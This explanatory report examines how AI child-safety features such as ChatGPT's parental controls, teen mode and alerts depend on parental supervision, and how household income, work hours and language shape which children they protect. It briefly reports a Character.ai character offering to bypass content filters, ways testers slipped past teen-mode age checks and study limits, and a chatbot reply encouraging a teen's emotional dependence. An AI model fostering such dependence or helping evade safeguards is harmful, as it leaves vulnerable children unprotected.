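# AI safety that depends on supervision, and the households least able to supervise

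## What is a safety design that depends on supervision, and which households can supervise least?

Consumer AI products, such as chatbots, voice assistants and the AI features inside games and social media apps, often come with safeguards for children. These may restrict what the product will discuss, limit when a child can use it, or alert an adult when a conversation turns worrying. Many do nothing until a parent switches them on, and a few do little unless the parent also keeps watching. Other safeguards depend on the user, who may be an eleven-year-old. For example, a reminder to check a chatbot's answers protects only users who check them.

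Families differ in how much supervision they can provide. A safeguard that works in a home with two adults who are back by six and fluent in the language of the settings menu may work badly in a home where the only adult works a late shift. Safeguards that depend on supervision may therefore mostly protect children who are already well protected.

### Three kinds of safeguard

Safeguards differ in who must act for them to work, how often, and what that person has to know. For example, there are three ways a company could build a night-time cut-off that stops a 14-year-old from talking to a chatbot at 2 a.m.

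A supervision-dependent safeguard is a protection that works only if a parent or user sets it up, watches or responds. Parental controls, meaning settings or linked accounts through which a parent limits or monitors a child's use, are the familiar example. To set a cut-off time for her son, a mother opens her own account, sends him an invitation, waits for him to accept it, finds the right menu and picks the hours. She must repeat the set-up for every new app, phone and account, and if her son can ask for another half hour, somebody has to answer him that night. She also has to know that the setting exists, which may be the biggest obstacle. Reminders to check a chatbot's answers are also supervision-dependent, and they require even more of the user, who must check every answer and know enough about the subject to notice a mistake.

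The company could instead switch the cut-off on at 10 p.m. for every account it believes to be a teenager's. This is a protective default, a safeguard that applies unless someone changes it. Its effect depends largely on who holds the override, the power to relax it. If the boy can turn off the cut-off himself, it is little more than a suggestion. If only a parent can, it stays on in homes where no parent ever opens the menu, which are the homes that parental controls miss.

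Finally, the company could use a built-in protection, which neither child nor parent can turn off. Injury-prevention researchers call protection that needs no action "passive". The family doesn't have to do anything but also has no say, so a 17-year-old who does her homework after an evening job loses the chatbot along with everyone else.

These categories overlap. A default that a parent can override becomes a supervision task once the child starts asking for an exemption. Defaults and built-in protections for minors also apply only to accounts that the company recognises as a minor's, so they depend on age assurance, which is any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. A 14-year-old who enters an adult's birth date gets neither, unless the company estimates that the user is a minor or a parent notices the false date.

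### What supervision takes

Supervision capacity is the time, knowledge, language, equipment and authority a household has to oversee AI use. A household can have plenty of one of these and none of another.

The time a household has for supervision depends first on how many adults live there. *Children's Family Structure, 2025* (Applegate, 2026) used census survey data to find that 21% of US children lived with a single parent in 2025, and 86% of those children lived with their mother. Teenagers are somewhat less likely than small children to have two parents at home. In 2023, 68% of 12- to 17-year-olds did, compared with 75% of children under six, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Three-Quarters of Children Younger Than 6 Years Old Live With Two Parents* (2023). Of mothers raising children without a spouse, 75.6% also had jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Among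 married-couple families with children*.

Low-paid workers are more likely to work evenings and nights, but most parents work days. In survey data from 2017–18, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 21.2% of full-time workers in the lowest quarter of earnings worked a schedule outside the regular daytime, compared with 8.3% in the highest quarter. Those figures include workers without children. Among parents the share was 12.5%, and among parents whose youngest child was 13 to 17 it was 10.6%.

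*Non-Traditional Child Care Demand* (Burroughs, 2026) gives more recent figures for families with children under six in which every parent is in the labour force. In 2024, 21% of these households had an adult who worked at least some of the time outside 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., down from 27% in 2014. Among those at or below the poverty line, the share was 32%, down from 38%. Only 4% of all the households had adults who worked mostly outside those hours. The census survey does not record when people leave work, so Burroughs estimated it from weekly hours, and the estimates exclude weekends. The true figures are probably higher.

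A parent's nonstandard work hours may limit supervision less when there is a second adult in the household. An older U.S. Census Bureau analysis, *Many Children Have Parents Who Work Nonstandard Schedules* (2018), found that 43% of children lived with a parent who worked outside weekday daytime hours. Among children with two working parents, however, only 18% had both parents on such schedules. If one parent works nights and the other works days, somebody may be home for more of the day than in a nine-to-five household, but a single parent has nobody to cover the other shift.

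Income seems to matter most for how much control parents have over their time. *For Working Parents, the Boundary Between Work and Family Is Often Blurred* (Minkin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,242 US working parents in March 2026 and sorted them into three tiers by adjusted 2025 family earnings. Among those who were not self-employed, 79% of the lower tier earned hourly pay, compared with 15% of the upper tier. In the lower tier, 52% said they would be extremely or very worried about losing pay if they took a day or two off for a sick child, compared with 8% in the upper tier. Only 12% of the lower tier had at least a fair amount of freedom to work from home, compared with 43% of the upper tier. Among all the working parents surveyed, 55% of the lower tier and 40% of the upper tier had at least sometimes missed a child's activity because of work in the past year.

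Other answers in the same survey show a smaller gap, or none. Unpredictable hours affected 14% of the lower tier and 7% of the upper, so most lower-income parents know when they will be working. Freedom to choose one's hours differed little by income. Lower-income parents were also far more likely to work part time (33% against 5%), which may leave them more time at home but less money.

None of these surveys measures the supervision of teenagers. The closest official measure comes from the American Time Use Survey, which records time an adult spends doing something else while a child is "in his or her care". That is roughly what keeping half an eye on a chatbot looks like. But the survey collects it only for children under 13, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) notes, and it therefore stops at the age where teen modes begin. (A teen mode is the version of an AI product applied to accounts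 known or predicted to belong to 13- to 17-year-olds.)

Knowledge of AI is harder to measure, but use at work gives a rough idea of who has experience with the technology. In the Federal Reserve's *Employment and Job Quality*, based on a 2025 survey, 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used generative AI in their job in the prior month, compared with 10% of workers with a high school degree or less. A parent who has never used a chatbot can still forbid one at bedtime, but may struggle to judge what a "memory" or "sensitive content" switch does.

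The standard official figure probably undercounts the children whose parents' limited English makes supervision harder. The federal table *Language spoken at home and difficulty speaking English* puts 4.2% of children aged 5 to 17, about 2.3 million, in limited-English households in 2022. It counts a household only if nobody aged 14 or over speaks English very well. A home where the parents struggle with English but their 15-year-old is fluent is therefore not counted, even though the teenager would have to translate the safety menu for the parents meant to supervise him.

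The Migration Policy Institute's *A Data Profile of Young Dual Language Learners* gives some idea of how many families fall into that gap, though only for children aged five and under. In 2019–23, a third of these children had a parent who spoke a language other than English at home. Of that third, 42% (about 14% of all young children) had at least one parent with limited English, but only 18% (about 6% of all young children) lived in linguistically isolated households. Some of the difference is families where the other parent speaks English well. A product with good menus in Spanish or Vietnamese would also remove much of the barrier.

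Equipment means that the adult and the child each have a device, an account and an internet connection. Authority means that both the law and the child recognise the adult's right to decide. Equipment and authority matter most when the adult in charge is not a parent.

### Grandparents, relatives and foster carers

*Kinship Families Since the Pandemic*, published in December 2025 by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that about 2.4 million US children outside foster care lived with grandparents, other relatives or family friends instead of their parents in 2023. These families are more likely than others to be poor. Grandparents raising grandchildren are 60 on average and more likely than the general population to have a disability. Officials in all three counties and three Tribes that GAO visited said technology was a new difficulty for some of these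 families, who may lack a computer or not know how to use one. The officials were discussing benefit applications and school forms, but a parental dashboard requires the same skills.

Estimates of how many children grandparents care for vary with the definition. Pew Research Center reports that 8% of children lived in a household headed by a grandparent in 2024, whether or not their parents also lived there. Brookings' *Grandparent caregivers and the safety net* puts the share of children with grandparent caregivers at 1.4% in 2023. Legal custody or guardianship would give these grandparents authority over a child's health, education and welfare, but Brookings notes that obtaining it takes time and money, and GAO found that carers without custody can struggle to make school and medical decisions. A consumer app is likely to be less strict than a hospital, and a grandmother can probably tick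 the box marked "parent or guardian" without showing papers, so her obstacles are more likely to be knowledge and equipment.

In foster care, limits on carers' authority constrain supervision. The Children's Bureau's *The AFCARS Dashboard* reports 331,747 children in US foster care on 30 September 2025. About 112,000 of them were aged 11 to 17, and 39% of all the children lived with relatives or kin. Federal law requires states to let foster parents make everyday decisions under a "reasonable and prudent parent standard". The definition, reproduced in the Youth Law Center's *Providing Normalcy for California Foster Youth* (2018), covers extracurricular, enrichment, cultural and social activities but does not mention phones or online accounts. Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Social Media* (2022), a federal tip sheet, warns that foster youth may be particularly vulnerable to inappropriate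 contact online and advises carers to ask the child's caseworker about safety needs.

An Australian example is more explicit. *Mobile devices, phones and social media in out of home care*, from Tasmania's Department for Education, Children and Young People, allows foster carers to make decisions about parental controls and screen time. They may not track or monitor a child through the phone, except in unusual cases that they raise with a child safety officer. They may look at what is on the phone only if they reasonably believe it holds something offensive or risky, and only with the child present and consenting. There are good privacy reasons for these rules, but they mean that carers can use safeguards that set limits and mostly can't use those that work by showing an adult the child's activity.

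### Why low income is only a proxy

Few studies of children's technology use measure how much supervision a household can provide. Most record income or the parents' education instead, and income is an imprecise proxy. Two-thirds of the working households in poverty that Burroughs studied had no working hours outside the standard day, while 40% of upper-income parents in the survey by Minkin and colleagues had missed a child's activities. A lower-income household may have a grandmother at home all afternoon, while both parents in a rich household may not get home until nine at night.

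Income also does not measure how much parents care. A mother who dreads losing a day's pay is responding to her employer's leave policy. In the same survey, 59% of lower-income employees had paid time off, compared with 94% of upper-income employees. Software settings are also a small part of what parents do. Researchers call all of it parental mediation, which includes both restrictive mediation (rules and limits) and active mediation (talking and joint use). A father who collects the phones at bedtime is supervising even if he has never linked an account. Even if lower-income families were found to use fewer parental controls, that would not show that they supervise less.

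### A claim that can fail

The claim at issue is that safeguards which depend on supervision leave children in lower-resourced households with more risk than other children, and that protective defaults would leave a smaller gap. A simple model shows what would have to be true:

residual risk = exposure × hazard × (1 − uptake × effectiveness)

Exposure is how much a group of children uses the product. Hazard is the expected harm from a given amount of use without a safeguard, and it is higher for more vulnerable children. Uptake is the share of eligible accounts or families with the safeguard active, and effectiveness is the share of harm it prevents where it is active. The test compares the results for two groups.

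Suppose exposure and hazard are equal across the groups, their product is 1, and every safeguard is half effective (0.5). The uptake figures below are invented.

| Safeguard | Uptake, better-resourced | Uptake, lower-resourced | Risk left, better-resourced | Risk left, lower-resourced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parental control that many use | 40% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Parental control that hardly anyone uses | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.9995 |
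| Default that most accounts keep | 90% | 85% | 0.55 | 0.575 |

With the widely used control, lower-resourced children carry about 19% more risk than the others. With the neglected control, almost no gap remains, even though better-resourced families are four times as likely to use it, because it protects almost no one. The default leaves a small gap, but lower-resourced children have a lower risk under it (0.575) than better-resourced children have under the widely used control (0.80). This last comparison assumes that the default is as effective as the control, which may not be true.

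When exposure, hazard and effectiveness are equal, the gap in risk is their product times the difference in uptake in percentage points. The ratio of the two groups' uptake is a poor guide to this gap. Because the gap grows with effectiveness, improving a parental control can widen it while making both groups safer, since a risk of 0.95 is still lower than a risk of 1. People who care most about total harm could reasonably judge such a control differently from people who care most about equality.

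The claim would fail if lower-resourced families used the controls as much as anyone, or if the controls didn't work, since uptake would then make no difference. It could also fail if lower-resourced children used the product less. In the 40% and 10% example, if their exposure were 0.8 times the other group's, their risk would be 0.76, below the better-resourced group's 0.80. The risks would be equal if their exposure were about 0.84 times the other group's.

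Even with equal uptake, the controls could protect the two groups unequally, because their effectiveness can also depend on how well parents are able to supervise. An alert that reaches a parent on a factory floor may go unread until morning. If 40% of both groups had the control but it worked half as well in one of them, the remaining risks would be 0.80 and 0.90. The model also assumes that the parents who turn controls on have children at average risk for their group. If these are mostly careful parents whose children are also careful, the controls prevent less harm than calculated.

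Where hardly anyone uses the controls, nearly all of any difference in risk between the groups has to come from exposure (how long children use the product) and hazard (how dangerous each hour is for them). If children in one group spent 50% more time with a chatbot, they would carry about 1.5 times the risk, and a child who is already isolated or in distress may be in more danger from the same hour of use. Exposure and hazard also depend on informal supervision that company figures on the use of controls don't capture, such as an aunt within earshot, a rule about phones at dinner, or an older brother who asks who the child is talking to. Risk could therefore concentrate on either lower-resourced or better-resourced children even if nobody had ever opened the product's parental controls.

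## What do AI products now ask of parents?

ChatGPT is probably the chatbot that most American parents have to deal with. In a 2026 survey, 40% of 9- to 17-year-olds mentioned it, far more than any other consumer chatbot, according to *ChatGPT for Teens* by the Youth AI Safety Institute. The Institute is the AI-testing arm of Common Sense Media, a US group that campaigns on children and technology. OpenAI has rebuilt ChatGPT's protections for teenagers in three steps: parental controls in September 2025, age prediction in January 2026, and a teen mode called ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's terms bar children under 13, so all three are meant for 13- to 17-year-olds.

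The first version of ChatGPT's parental controls left most of the work to parents. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) reported that it came out a month after the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide sued OpenAI. A stricter filter on content such as violent roleplay and viral challenges switched on once a parent and a teenager had linked their accounts. At the time, OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) recommended linking as the most effective way to get a teenager the age-appropriate version.

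By January, teenagers who gave their real age at sign-up got extra content protections automatically, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). A 15-year-old whose mother had never heard of parental controls now had a stricter filter without anyone in the family having to turn it on. Less than four months earlier, that safeguard had depended on parental supervision, as several others still do.

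### Linking an account

To supervise a child's chatbot use, a parent first has to know about it. In a fall 2025 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of parents of teenagers said their teen used chatbots, 18% said their teen did not, and about three in ten weren't sure. More than nine in ten parents had heard of chatbots, so many know that chatbots exist but not whether their own teen uses them.

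The controls are available to every ChatGPT user, including those who don't pay. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* sets out the procedure. The parent needs her own ChatGPT account. On the web, she opens the parental controls in her settings, selects "Add family member", enters her son's phone number or email address and sends an invitation. Nothing changes until he accepts. He can also invite her instead. If his link opens ChatGPT without showing anything to accept, he has to sign in on the web to the account that matches the address she used and look for the invitation in his settings. Setup may take five minutes, or an evening if he has three email addresses and can't remember which one he signed up with.

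The teenager's agreement matters more than the setup steps, because a parent can't link the accounts alone. Either of them can unlink at any time, although OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager does it. A parent can threaten to take the phone away, but that authority doesn't come from the software. There is a case for this design, because some teenagers have good reason to keep a parent away from their account, and others may accept a link more readily if they know they can leave.

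Each teenager can link to only one adult at a time. This limit matters most in families that share care between households or generations. Two parents who live together can tell each other what they learn, but parents who live apart have to choose which of them gets the alerts. A mother who works nights can't add the grandmother who is at home with her son.

After linking accounts, a parent has eleven settings to consider. Eight are on by default, but only one of them, the content filter, restricts anything. The other seven allow voice conversations, image generation, saved memories, a health feature, two kinds of internet access for ChatGPT's work tools, and the use of the teenager's conversations to improve OpenAI's models. The three settings that would limit or redirect a teenager's use are off by default. These are Quiet Hours, when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT, and two settings that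 start new chats in Study mode, which gives hints and questions before answers. Linking the accounts without changing any settings signs the parent up for alerts but changes little else.

OpenAI has made some of this easier. A parent can ask ChatGPT in ordinary words to change a setting for a linked teenager and then approve the change, which should help people who find menus confusing. If it works equally well in other languages, it would help parents with limited English too. But parents still have to set Quiet Hours and Study Hours in the menu.

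Language may also affect how soon parents hear about changes. In July 2026 OpenAI began alerting parents when it bans a linked teenager's account over violent activity. One copy of the Traditional Chinese page for *Introducing parental controls* had a Chinese title, but its notice about the new alerts was in English. A copy of the German page for OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) had German menus around an English announcement. OpenAI may have translated both since, and browsers can translate a page in seconds, so this is a small barrier for anyone who already knows the page exists.

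### What teenagers get without a linked parent

ChatGPT for Teens switches on when an account's owner gives an age between 13 and 17, or when OpenAI estimates that the owner is under 18. A parent doesn't have to turn it on. The table shows what a teenager gets whether or not a parent is involved.

| Safeguard | With no linked parent | With a linked parent |
|---|---|---|
| "Reduce sensitive content" filter | On, and the teenager can't turn it off | On, but the parent may be able to turn it off |
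| Rules against romantic language and claims to have feelings | Apply | Apply |
| Reminders about breaks and homework | Appear | Appear |
| Study mode | The teenager can choose it | The parent can make new chats start in it |
| Quiet Hours | Only if the teenager sets them | The parent can set them |
| Alerts about self-harm, disordered eating or violence | None | On |
| Use of chats to improve OpenAI's models | On unless the teenager opts out | On unless the parent opts out |

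According to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, a linked parent may be able to turn off the content filter, but a teenager can't. For a teenager already in teen mode, linking to a parent can therefore loosen this filter but not tighten it.

Time limits and alerts, by contrast, depend on the parent. Roughly speaking, OpenAI now takes responsibility for what ChatGPT will discuss with a teenager, while the parent remains responsible for when the teenager uses it and for stepping in when something is wrong. The privacy default favours the company, because OpenAI can use a teenager's conversations to help train its models until someone turns that setting off.

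If a teenager signs up with an adult's birth date, all of these defaults depend on age prediction, in which a model estimates from behaviour whether a user is under 18. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals that include how long the account has existed, when the person uses it and the general topics they discuss. An adult misclassified as a teenager can have the defaults lifted by giving a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company.

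Parents have less power over the opposite mistake, when OpenAI concludes that a teenager is an adult. OpenAI notifies the parent before it removes the teen protections from a linked account, but according to its *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, only the teenager can prove the conclusion wrong. A 16-year-old who is about to get the adult version has little reason to do that quickly. A parent with access to the child's account can quickly check in the settings whether OpenAI is treating the user as under 18.

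OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many families have linked accounts, either overall or by income. When the teen mode launched, Torney and Radesky, both connected with Common Sense Media, listed that number in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* as one of the things outsiders didn't know. They also asked how well OpenAI detects teenagers who give a false age or use ChatGPT without logging in. Without uptake figures, nobody outside the company can calculate how much the alerts and time limits reduce risk, or for whom.

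### The October 2026 test

The Youth AI Safety Institute published the most detailed outside test of these protections on 7 October 2026. It had tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and August, so it could run the same prompts again after the launch. It sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. The Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until the protections worked.

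Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, as ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) noted. The Institute says it has full editorial independence. It also showed OpenAI a draft and made some corrections. The funding hardly seems to have softened the verdict in this case.

ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay before and after the launch, and it generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. These protections work without a parent's involvement. Other parts of the teen mode were weaker. OpenAI had said that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence, but when a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to it too much, its reply included "You don't have to stop talking to me." The testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts.

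The test of crisis support used 390 mental-health prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific professional or a general medical service. ChatGPT offered at least one of these in 77% of the 201 cases before the launch and 74% after it. The difference is about six prompts, too few to show that the teen mode made matters worse overall. On the prompts about suicide and self-harm, the share was 88% both times, below the Institute's 95% standard.

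The kind of help ChatGPT offered changed more than the amount. It named a hotline in 33% of the 201 cases before the launch and 23% after. Referrals to a specific professional fell from 68% to 58%, while advice to speak to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The Institute's clinicians thought much of the advice was sound, and talking to an adult is often the best thing a teenager in trouble can do. But that advice works better for some teenagers than for others. A girl whose mother is at work until morning, or who is afraid of her father, may get help sooner from a hotline.

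The answers also became harder to read. On matched prompts, their average reading level rose from about eighth grade to nearly tenth grade, even though they were about half as long. A 13-year-old who reads below grade level or is still learning English may not follow an answer that mentions "electrolytes" and "compensatory running".

OpenAI disputes the finding on referrals. The company told Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, that its own larger-scale data show more hotline resources appearing for under-18 users over the period. Both could be true, because the Institute measured a rate on a fixed set of prompts, whereas a rise in what real users see could also come from more teenagers using ChatGPT or more of them raising these subjects. The Institute's comparison also has weaknesses. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, which would make it hard to isolate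 the effect of the teen mode, and the Institute didn't calculate how well its raters agreed.

The age test shows that a child with a false birth date can spend at least a week outside ChatGPT's teen mode, a narrower conclusion than some headlines drew. Testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They eventually wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen mode. OpenAI responded that age prediction deliberately uses several signals and can take up to two weeks, and that users meanwhile get some added content protections, though weaker ones than in the teen mode. The test was too short to show what happens after two weeks. Even so, OpenAI had said in January that it would default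 to a safer experience when it was unsure of someone's age, and a user who says he is 13 ought to raise some doubt.

The study tools were also easy to avoid. During Study Hours set by a parent, a teenager could leave Study mode without opening any settings, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment the testers gave it. OpenAI told Fried that it had intentionally allowed this flexibility after advice from education experts and teenagers. That is reasonable for a motivated 17-year-old, but OpenAI's launch announcement quotes a Miami maths teacher who recommends these tools partly because not every student has someone at home to help. Students without that help also have nobody at home to notice when they skip the explanations.

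### Relying on alerts

Alerts require the least daily effort from parents, so they should suit those who can't supervise. OpenAI's systems flag a conversation, and trained staff review concerns about self-harm or disordered eating before OpenAI contacts the linked parent by email, text message or push notification. OpenAI aims to do this within an hour. The parent learns the type of concern but doesn't see the conversation.

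To find out what triggers an alert, the Institute created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent account before any conversation began. Testers played four teenagers, one who was suicidal, one who was harming herself and two who had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All of them contained explicit disclosures, but no alerts arrived.

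OpenAI replied that most of this testing may have started and finished before the parental controls were fully active. It told the Institute that accounts need to have been linked for about three hours before alerts can go out, and it then added this delay to its help pages. The Institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Fowler (2026), who works with the Institute, writes in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that alerts also failed "well beyond that window". The Institute didn't publish how many accounts fell on each side, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from its result. Alerts about disordered eating also went live only on 10 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI announced them, so any test of those two characters before that date was certain to fail.

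The linking delay can't explain the results from the Institute's older accounts, which it had used for weeks. Testers sent 792 prompts that the psychiatrists thought called for a crisis resource, using one account before the launch and another after it. These produced four alerts. The two before the launch came three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message. The two after the launch came within an hour of testing on those topics. Many of the 792 prompts concerned conditions such as psychosis that OpenAI doesn't claim the alerts cover, so four alerts is a better result than it first appears. The Institute concluded that alerts depend on a history of worrying conversations. That may be right, but the older accounts also gave OpenAI's systems hundreds more chances to catch something, and the test can't separate the two explanations.

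Claude, Gemini and Meta AI also missed signs of mental-health trouble in an earlier Common Sense Media test on teenagers' accounts, although that test looked at the chatbots' replies, not at messages to parents. Alerts can be quicker, however. When the Institute tested some AI mental-health apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

A missed alert matters more in some families than in others. A father who eats dinner with his daughter every night may notice that she has stopped finishing her food, even without an alert. A father who drives a truck and is home at weekends may have linked the accounts precisely because he can't be there to notice. Even if alerts miss the same share of cases for both men, the second man's daughter is less protected because he has no other way of finding out.

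The second father also has to judge what it means when no alert comes. Suppose that in a given month one linked teenager in a hundred tells ChatGPT something that should trigger an alert. If alerts caught nine in ten of these cases, a month without one would lower the chance that his daughter had said such a thing from 1% to about 0.1%. If they caught one in ten, the chance would still be about 0.9%, and he would have learned almost nothing. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real catch rate. The first few hours after linking matter too, since a parent may well link the accounts on the day something frightens him.

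He is probably better off with the alerts if he would otherwise have known nothing, since even an alert that works one time in ten is worth having. The danger is that he stops doing something that worked better, such as phoning home each evening or asking an aunt to look in. Common Sense Media worries about this kind of false confidence, but its test measured the software, not what parents did because of it.

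A parent who receives an alert still has to act on it. The Institute received two alerts after the launch, and neither included the time of the conversation, so a parent who reads one at the end of a shift can't tell whether the conversation took place in the last ten minutes or that morning. OpenAI advises parents to ask about the teenager's immediate safety, listen without judgment and help them contact a trusted person, a professional or a helpline. These steps are harder for a parent who is at work. In 2025 the company said it was working out when to contact emergency services if it believed a life was in danger and couldn't reach a parent.

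As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor the Institute appears to have published a retest. The only change the Institute reports since its test is that the help page now has information for parents about the delay after linking.

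## Are children in poorer households more exposed to AI risks?

American teenagers in poorer households are somewhat less likely than others to use chatbots. Among children who use AI, however, those from poorer homes are more likely to confide in it. Poorer teenagers are also more likely to have used Character.ai, an app for chatting with invented characters. Their parents tend to know less about AI, though the size of that gap varies by country and survey question. Whether poorer children are more exposed therefore depends on the risk.

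### How many use AI at all

The most detailed figures on teenagers come from Pew Research Center's fall 2025 survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 and one parent of each. The polling company Ipsos drew the families from a panel recruited mainly by picking home addresses at random. Ipsos gives panel members internet access and a device if they need them, so the survey could reach homes that an ordinary online poll would miss. But another 449 parents did not agree to let Ipsos contact their teenager, and the busiest parents may be the least likely to join a survey panel.

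Pew sorts the families into three income brackets: 300 had less than $30,000 a year, 431 had $30,000 to $74,999, and 727 had $75,000 or more. The margin of error for teenagers is 7.9 percentage points in the lowest bracket and 4.2 in the highest, so small differences between brackets may be due to chance.

*Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports that 56% of teenagers in the lowest income bracket used chatbots, 60% in the middle and 66% in the highest. The gap was wider for ChatGPT, with usage at 48%, 53% and 62%. If ChatGPT is dangerous for teenagers, a larger share of well-off teenagers than poor ones is exposed to that danger.

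These figures count anyone who uses a chatbot, however often. Pew did not publish how often teenagers in each income bracket use chatbots, but it found that 54% of the lowest bracket and 49% of the middle one were online "almost constantly", compared with 35% of the highest. Poorer teenagers who use chatbots may therefore spend more time on them, but this is a guess.

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) found that 86% of children used AI of some kind, with similar shares in every income bracket. The survey questioned 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026, also from a randomly recruited panel and in English or Spanish. Its income brackets are under $50,000, $50,000 to just under $100,000, and $100,000 or more, so a family on $40,000 falls in its lowest bracket but in Pew's middle one.

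The two surveys probably differ because they count different things. Common Sense Media included the AI summaries that appear above search results, which 75% of children had used or seen. Children may see these summaries when they search for something, without seeking out a chatbot. Linking a child's ChatGPT account to a parent's doesn't give the parent control over them.

### Character.ai and other products

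Character.ai is used more in lower-income households, the opposite of the pattern for ChatGPT. In Pew's survey, 15% of the lowest income bracket and 13% of the middle one used it, compared with 7% of the highest. Its users can talk to characters based on real or fictional people, or create their own, and many of the characters offer friendship or romance.

For *Me, myself and AI* (2025), researchers from Internet Matters, a British online-safety organisation, posed as a 12-year-old boy and a 15-year-old girl on three chatbots for 17 days. On Character.ai they found a user-made character called "Filter Bypass", which had more than 180,000 interactions and offered to help people get round the app's content filters. Parents could receive emails about how long their child spent on the app and with which characters, but couldn't block a character or limit the length of a conversation.

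In late 2025, poorer teenagers were about twice as likely as well-off ones to use Character.ai, which had weak parental controls. Even so, only 14% of teenagers in households with incomes below $75,000 used it, while 52% used ChatGPT. A few weeks after Pew's survey, the company behind Character.ai announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. Some of its teenage users may have moved to similar apps, which the survey didn't ask about.

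Use of the other chatbots differed little by income. In the lowest income bracket, 23% used Meta AI, which people often encounter inside social media apps, compared with 25% in the middle bracket and 18% in the highest. For Gemini, the figures were 19%, 25% and 23%.

### Homework and confidences

Income differences are clearest in what children use AI for. The table shows the share of AI users in every Common Sense Media income bracket who had ever used AI for each purpose.

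| Purpose | Under $50,000 | $50,000 to under $100,000 | $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fun or entertainment | 88% | 88% | 89% |
| Help with schoolwork | 83% | 84% | 87% |
| Advice about their future | 54% | 49% | 44% |
| Advice about their health or body | 65% | 58% | 48% |
| Practising conversations or social skills | 54% | 40% | 30% |
| Discussing feelings or personal problems | 49% | 35% | 28% |

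Children in every income bracket reported using AI for fun and schoolwork, the first two rows, at about the same rate. The brackets differ only on the four personal uses, and on each of these the difference between the lowest and highest brackets is too large to be explained by chance. Poorer children did not simply say yes to more questions, because that would also have raised their figures in the first two rows.

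However, the "ever" measure counts a girl who once asked a chatbot how to apologise to a friend the same as one who talks to it every night. Across all incomes, 37% of AI users had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, but only 13% did so at least weekly, and 14% did so less than once a month.

Pew's survey can't confirm the pattern because Pew published no income breakdown for teenagers who seek emotional support from chatbots. Overall, 12% of teenagers in the survey said they had done so, far fewer than in Common Sense Media's survey. Wording probably explains part of the difference, since more teenagers will admit to discussing a problem than to getting emotional support. Pew did find a difference by race, with 21% of Black teenagers, 13% of Hispanic teenagers and 8% of white teenagers having sought such support. Neither survey reports race and income together, so it's unclear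 how much of the income gap is due to other factors, such as race.

Poorer teenagers also rely more heavily on chatbots for schoolwork, although teenagers across income brackets are about equally likely to use AI for it. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the same Pew survey, found that 20% of teenagers in the lowest income bracket did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, compared with 15% in the middle bracket and 7% in the highest. Poorer teenagers therefore have more chatbot answers to check.

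A child with nobody to talk to may be better off confiding in a chatbot than keeping their troubles to themselves, and the chatbot may point them towards help. Among chatbot users in Common Sense Media's lowest income bracket, 39% said a chatbot had told them where to get mental-health support, compared with 20% in the middle bracket and 15% in the highest. That may mean poorer children get more help from chatbots, that they more often say things that call for it, or both. Either way, poorer children have more at stake when a chatbot handles such a conversation badly.

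Some parents also approve of their teenager getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot. Pew found that 30% of parents in the lowest income bracket would be okay with this, compared with 16% in the middle bracket and 18% in the highest. These parents may have fewer alternatives to offer, or may have found chatbots helpful themselves. Their teenagers' late-night conversations are not a failure of supervision in the ordinary sense, since the parents know, or think they know, what they are allowing. Parents in the lowest bracket were more cautious about other uses. Only 67% were okay with a teenager using a chatbot to search for information, compared with 83% in the highest bracket, and 55% were okay with using one for fun, compared with 73%.

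### What parents know

The largest reported gap in parents' knowledge comes from Britain. *Deepening existing divides* (Lai, 2026) used Internet Matters' survey data to compare parents in households earning up to £10,000 a year with those in households earning £80,000 or more. In the lowest bracket, 7% said they knew a lot about AI, compared with 50% in the highest, and 28% had used ChatGPT, compared with 76%. Parents in the lowest bracket were also more likely to be unsure whether their child had used a chatbot (34%, compared with 12%).

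Lai doesn't say how many of the 2,000 parents surveyed were in the lowest income bracket, and few British families have incomes that low. But even if there were only 50, the margin of error on the 34% would be about 13 points, and the true figure would probably still be well above 12%. So the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

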